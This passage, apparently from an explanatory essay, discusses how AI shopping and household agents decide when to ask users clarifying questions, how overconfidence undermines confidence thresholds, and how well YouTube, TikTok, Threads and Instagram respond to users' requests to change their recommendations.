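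Someone who asks for a shirt without naming a colour may not care about the colour. The benchmark assumes the person had a particular colour in mind, because Matsnev made the vague requests by removing details from specific ones. Some of the agents' failures to ask might have been sensible with real customers.

Training may work better than instructions. Matsnev cites SAGE-Agent, in which training a small model to ask for clarification raised its accuracy at doing so from 36.5% to 65.2%. Training can also have the opposite effect. Meta found that training on thumbs-ups made its chatbot characters answer instead of asking.

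### What overconfidence does to a threshold

Matsnev also compared the agents' confidence with how often they completed their tasks. Under all three sets of instructions, every model was more confident than its results justified. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the test and the instructions.

The GPT-5.1 agent's confidence still helped to separate successes from failures in some settings. A successful task had a higher final confidence score than a failed one 81% to 90% of the time in the original shop tasks, which had no details removed, and 85% to 95% of the time in the household tasks. On copies of real websites, the figure was only 42% to 73%, where chance would give 50%. Success in the shop means finding a product that matches the full request, so the shop figures mix the agent's understanding of a stated preference with its skill at shopping.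 GPT-5.1 is also well behind the newest models.

Good ranking with inflated numbers can make a simple rule useless. Suppose an assistant has instructions to ask whenever its confidence is below 70%, and these are its results on 100 tasks when it doesn't ask:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 85% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 75% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

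The assistant never asks, although 44 of the 100 tasks fail. Its average confidence is 87% and its success rate is 56%.

A developer can recalibrate the assistant by replacing each stated confidence level with the success rate observed at that level. The 85% becomes 50% and the 75% becomes 20%, so on similar tasks the assistant will ask 60 times in 100. Those 60 tasks include 36 of the 44 that would otherwise fail. Recalibration doesn't change how the tasks rank by confidence, so the developer could have achieved the same result by raising the threshold to 90%, but would still have needed records of past successes and failures to know to choose 90%.

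Those records may not apply elsewhere. Using Matsnev's method, GPT-5.1 completed 59% of the original household tasks but only 19% of the website tasks. A correction based on the household tasks would leave it badly overconfident on the website tasks. Recalibration also can't help where confidence doesn't separate successes from failures, as with the flat feed.

Low confidence is also not always a good reason to ask the user a question. An agent may be unsure because the website is confusing, and then it won't help for the user to restate what they want. This is why Matsnev separated the agent's confidence in its action from its uncertainty about the request.

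The separate score needs its own threshold, however, and the models responded differently to the same change in it. In the household, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the share rose from 93% to 98%, and fewer of its questions were unnecessary. Each figure comes from a single run of about 100 tasks, so part of the gap between the models is chance, but it is too large to dismiss. A developer who switched models and kept the threshold could turn an assistant that often asks into one that almost never does.

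### What asking costs

Questions interrupt people, and someone who uses an assistant to save time won't want to supervise every step. Deciding whether to ask may also take effort. Matsnev found that the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest instructions to 27.0% with the most elaborate ones, and suggests that agents used their limited reasoning to debate whether the request was clear. The average drop is small enough that it may be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's drop on the website tasks was much larger, from 32% to 19%.

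Because people tire of answering questions, an assistant needs to choose its questions well. In the example above, suppose people answer only 20 questions carefully, and a careful answer prevents failure in half of the tasks that would otherwise fail. If the assistant asks about all 60 tasks in random order, the careful answers prevent about six failures. If it asks only about the 20 tasks where its confidence is lowest, they prevent eight, and people face a third as many questions.

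A careless answer can be worse than none. Someone who clicks "yes" to get rid of a question has given little evidence of what they want, but an assistant that takes the answer at face value will become more certain that it knows. The value of asking depends on how reliable the answers are, as in the off-switch game with a human who makes mistakes. Asking constantly may make the answers less reliable.

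### An assistant that plans around its uncertainty

The assistants in Matsnev's study had to be told to consider whether they understood the request. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues instead made uncertainty about the goal part of the training problem. Their assistant helps someone build a structure in the block-building game Minecraft without being told what the structure is. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to consider one by one.

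The method extends AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for playing chess and Go. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and how valuable each action would be, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible future moves. It can place blocks that are probably right and wait to place the rest until it has watched the person longer. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

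This shows that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of possible goals, which earlier versions had not attempted. It is still far from an assistant for daily life. The researchers knew what kinds of goals were possible, and a finished building is easy to compare with its plan, but there is no such plan for a person's career or diet. The goal in the game also stays fixed while the assistant is helping, whereas a person's goals can change. If the model of human behaviour were wrong, the assistant could infer the wrong goal from what it watched, like the robot whose model of hotels left out noise.

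### Telling YouTube to stop

YouTube has let users reject recommendations for years. The largest independent test of whether this works came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers and nearly 568 million videos. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube.

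Mozilla randomly assigned people to groups in which the same button did different things. For the control group it sent YouTube nothing. For the others it sent one of YouTube's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video someone had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the later one as a bad recommendation. Mozilla's summary of the report gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

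| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The extension assigned the signals at random and everyone saw the same button, so differences in who chose to complain can't easily explain these results. But the volunteers may be unusual because, as Tubefilter (2022) noted, they chose to take part. Tubefilter also noted that Mozilla competes with Google, YouTube's owner, in web browsers.

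The percentages come from pairs that Mozilla had picked out as likely to be similar. Across all recommendations, only about 2.3% were bad even in the control group, according to Mozilla's account of the experiment, *Meager and inadequate*. If the best button prevented 43% of those, the rate would fall to 1.3%, or one fewer bad recommendation in every hundred. That reduction may still matter to someone trying to avoid war footage.

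The Independent reported that YouTube told the New York Times its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers. YouTube also said that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. The reply is partly fair, because someone who rejects one news clip may still want other news, and Mozilla's research assistants, rather than the volunteers, decided which later videos were too similar. But the policy also overrides something the user has said.

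The reply doesn't explain why rejected channels sometimes came back. After people told YouTube not to recommend a channel, 0.1% of their later recommendations still came from it, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Some people may have later watched the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts this explains every case.

In the same experiment, among people who used the controls at most 50 times, those with Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those with only YouTube's own menus. The two groups didn't differ measurably in how many videos they watched. Many people apparently wanted to correct their recommendations but found the menus too much trouble.

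### One refusal against 200 viewings

A second test of YouTube's buttons seems to contradict Mozilla's. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used bots that each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then tried 40 times to remove the topic with a single method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the homepage recommendations on the topic, although it was the least effective signal in Mozilla's experiment.

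The bots differed from Mozilla's volunteers in that they rejected the topic over and over and watched nothing else in between. A simple tally shows how much this could matter. Suppose a feed has shown someone 200 cooking videos, and they watched 180. It puts the chance that they will watch the next one at 90%. If it counts a press of "Not interested" as five unwatched videos, one press lowers the estimate to

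180 / (200 + 5) ≈ 88%,

and cooking probably stays near the top of the feed. Forty presses lower it to

180 / (200 + 200) = 45%.

A single press would have to count as more than 160 unwatched videos to bring the estimate below 50%. A press would also have more effect if the feed used fewer past videos. With only the last 20, 18 of which the person watched, one press would lower the estimate to 72%.

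Platforms don't publish enough to show whether their feeds work like this, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that adds refusals to a long viewing record. The 88% estimate may be right about what the person will watch, but it gives too little weight to the refusal as evidence of what they want to see.

Both studies found weaker effects on the recommendations shown beside a video. For the bots, no method changed these recommendations significantly. Mozilla suggests that YouTube bases them more on the current video and less on feedback.

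Many people also don't know these buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of those who use YouTube had never heard of "Not interested". Even fewer had heard of "Don't recommend channel", although the people who had used it rated it the most effective.

### When a rejected topic returns

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested what happens on TikTok after someone stops objecting. The researchers made copies of accounts with identical viewing histories to compare different reactions to the same feed. In a trial with cooking videos, these videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". This last share was about the same as for a new user.

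The researchers then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After objecting to a topic for 200 videos, some accounts began watching it again while matched accounts kept objecting. The topic became significantly more common in 11 of the 15 trials among accounts that had only skipped the videos, and in five among those that had pressed "Not interested".

The topic's return may be justified, because watching again is new evidence of what a person wants. Someone who was tired of cooking videos in March may like them in June. But a person trying to give up betting may also watch betting videos again while still wanting to stop. Viewing data alone can't distinguish these two cases, so a good time to ask is when someone's behaviour conflicts with an earlier refusal.

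These results come from bots that only watched, skipped and objected. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that data obtained after its audit suggested TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits. Tests with bots could therefore understate how much a real person's objections affect recommendations.

### Asking a feed in plain language

Platforms have recently begun to let people describe what they want in words. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), Threads users can ask for more or less of something in a public post beginning "Dear Algo", and their feed will adjust for three days. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes a page that lists the topics shaping a person's recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. The page has covered the whole app since June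 2026. YouTube has tested a separate feed that people create by typing a request.

Instagram's list is especially relevant to overconfidence because it shows people some of the system's guesses before asking for corrections. Someone who finds "weddings" on the list after buying one wedding present can correct that guess instead of rejecting wedding videos one at a time. The list doesn't show how confident the system was in each guess, and offering a control isn't evidence that using it changes the feed. A convincing test would involve ignoring some requests at random, as Mozilla did for its control group, and asking people whether their feeds had improved.

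Stating preferences in words also has limits. *Bonsai* (2025) studied a tool for building feeds from written descriptions. Participants mostly found it natural to start by describing what they wanted, but some had trouble putting their interests into words, and some wanted to point to examples of posts they liked or disliked. A system that treated the first description as complete would make the same mistake as Matsnev's shopping agents.

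These controls also tend to be temporary, while the record of behaviour keeps growing. A three-day limit suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television programme better than someone who never wants to see diet advice again. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* reports that the custom feed works only for people who keep their watch and search history switched on. According to YouTube's help page, the request eventually expires, but videos watched in the custom feed join the person's ordinary watch history and may influence their main recommendations. Someone who asks for wedding videos while planning a party could therefore still get them long after the request expires.
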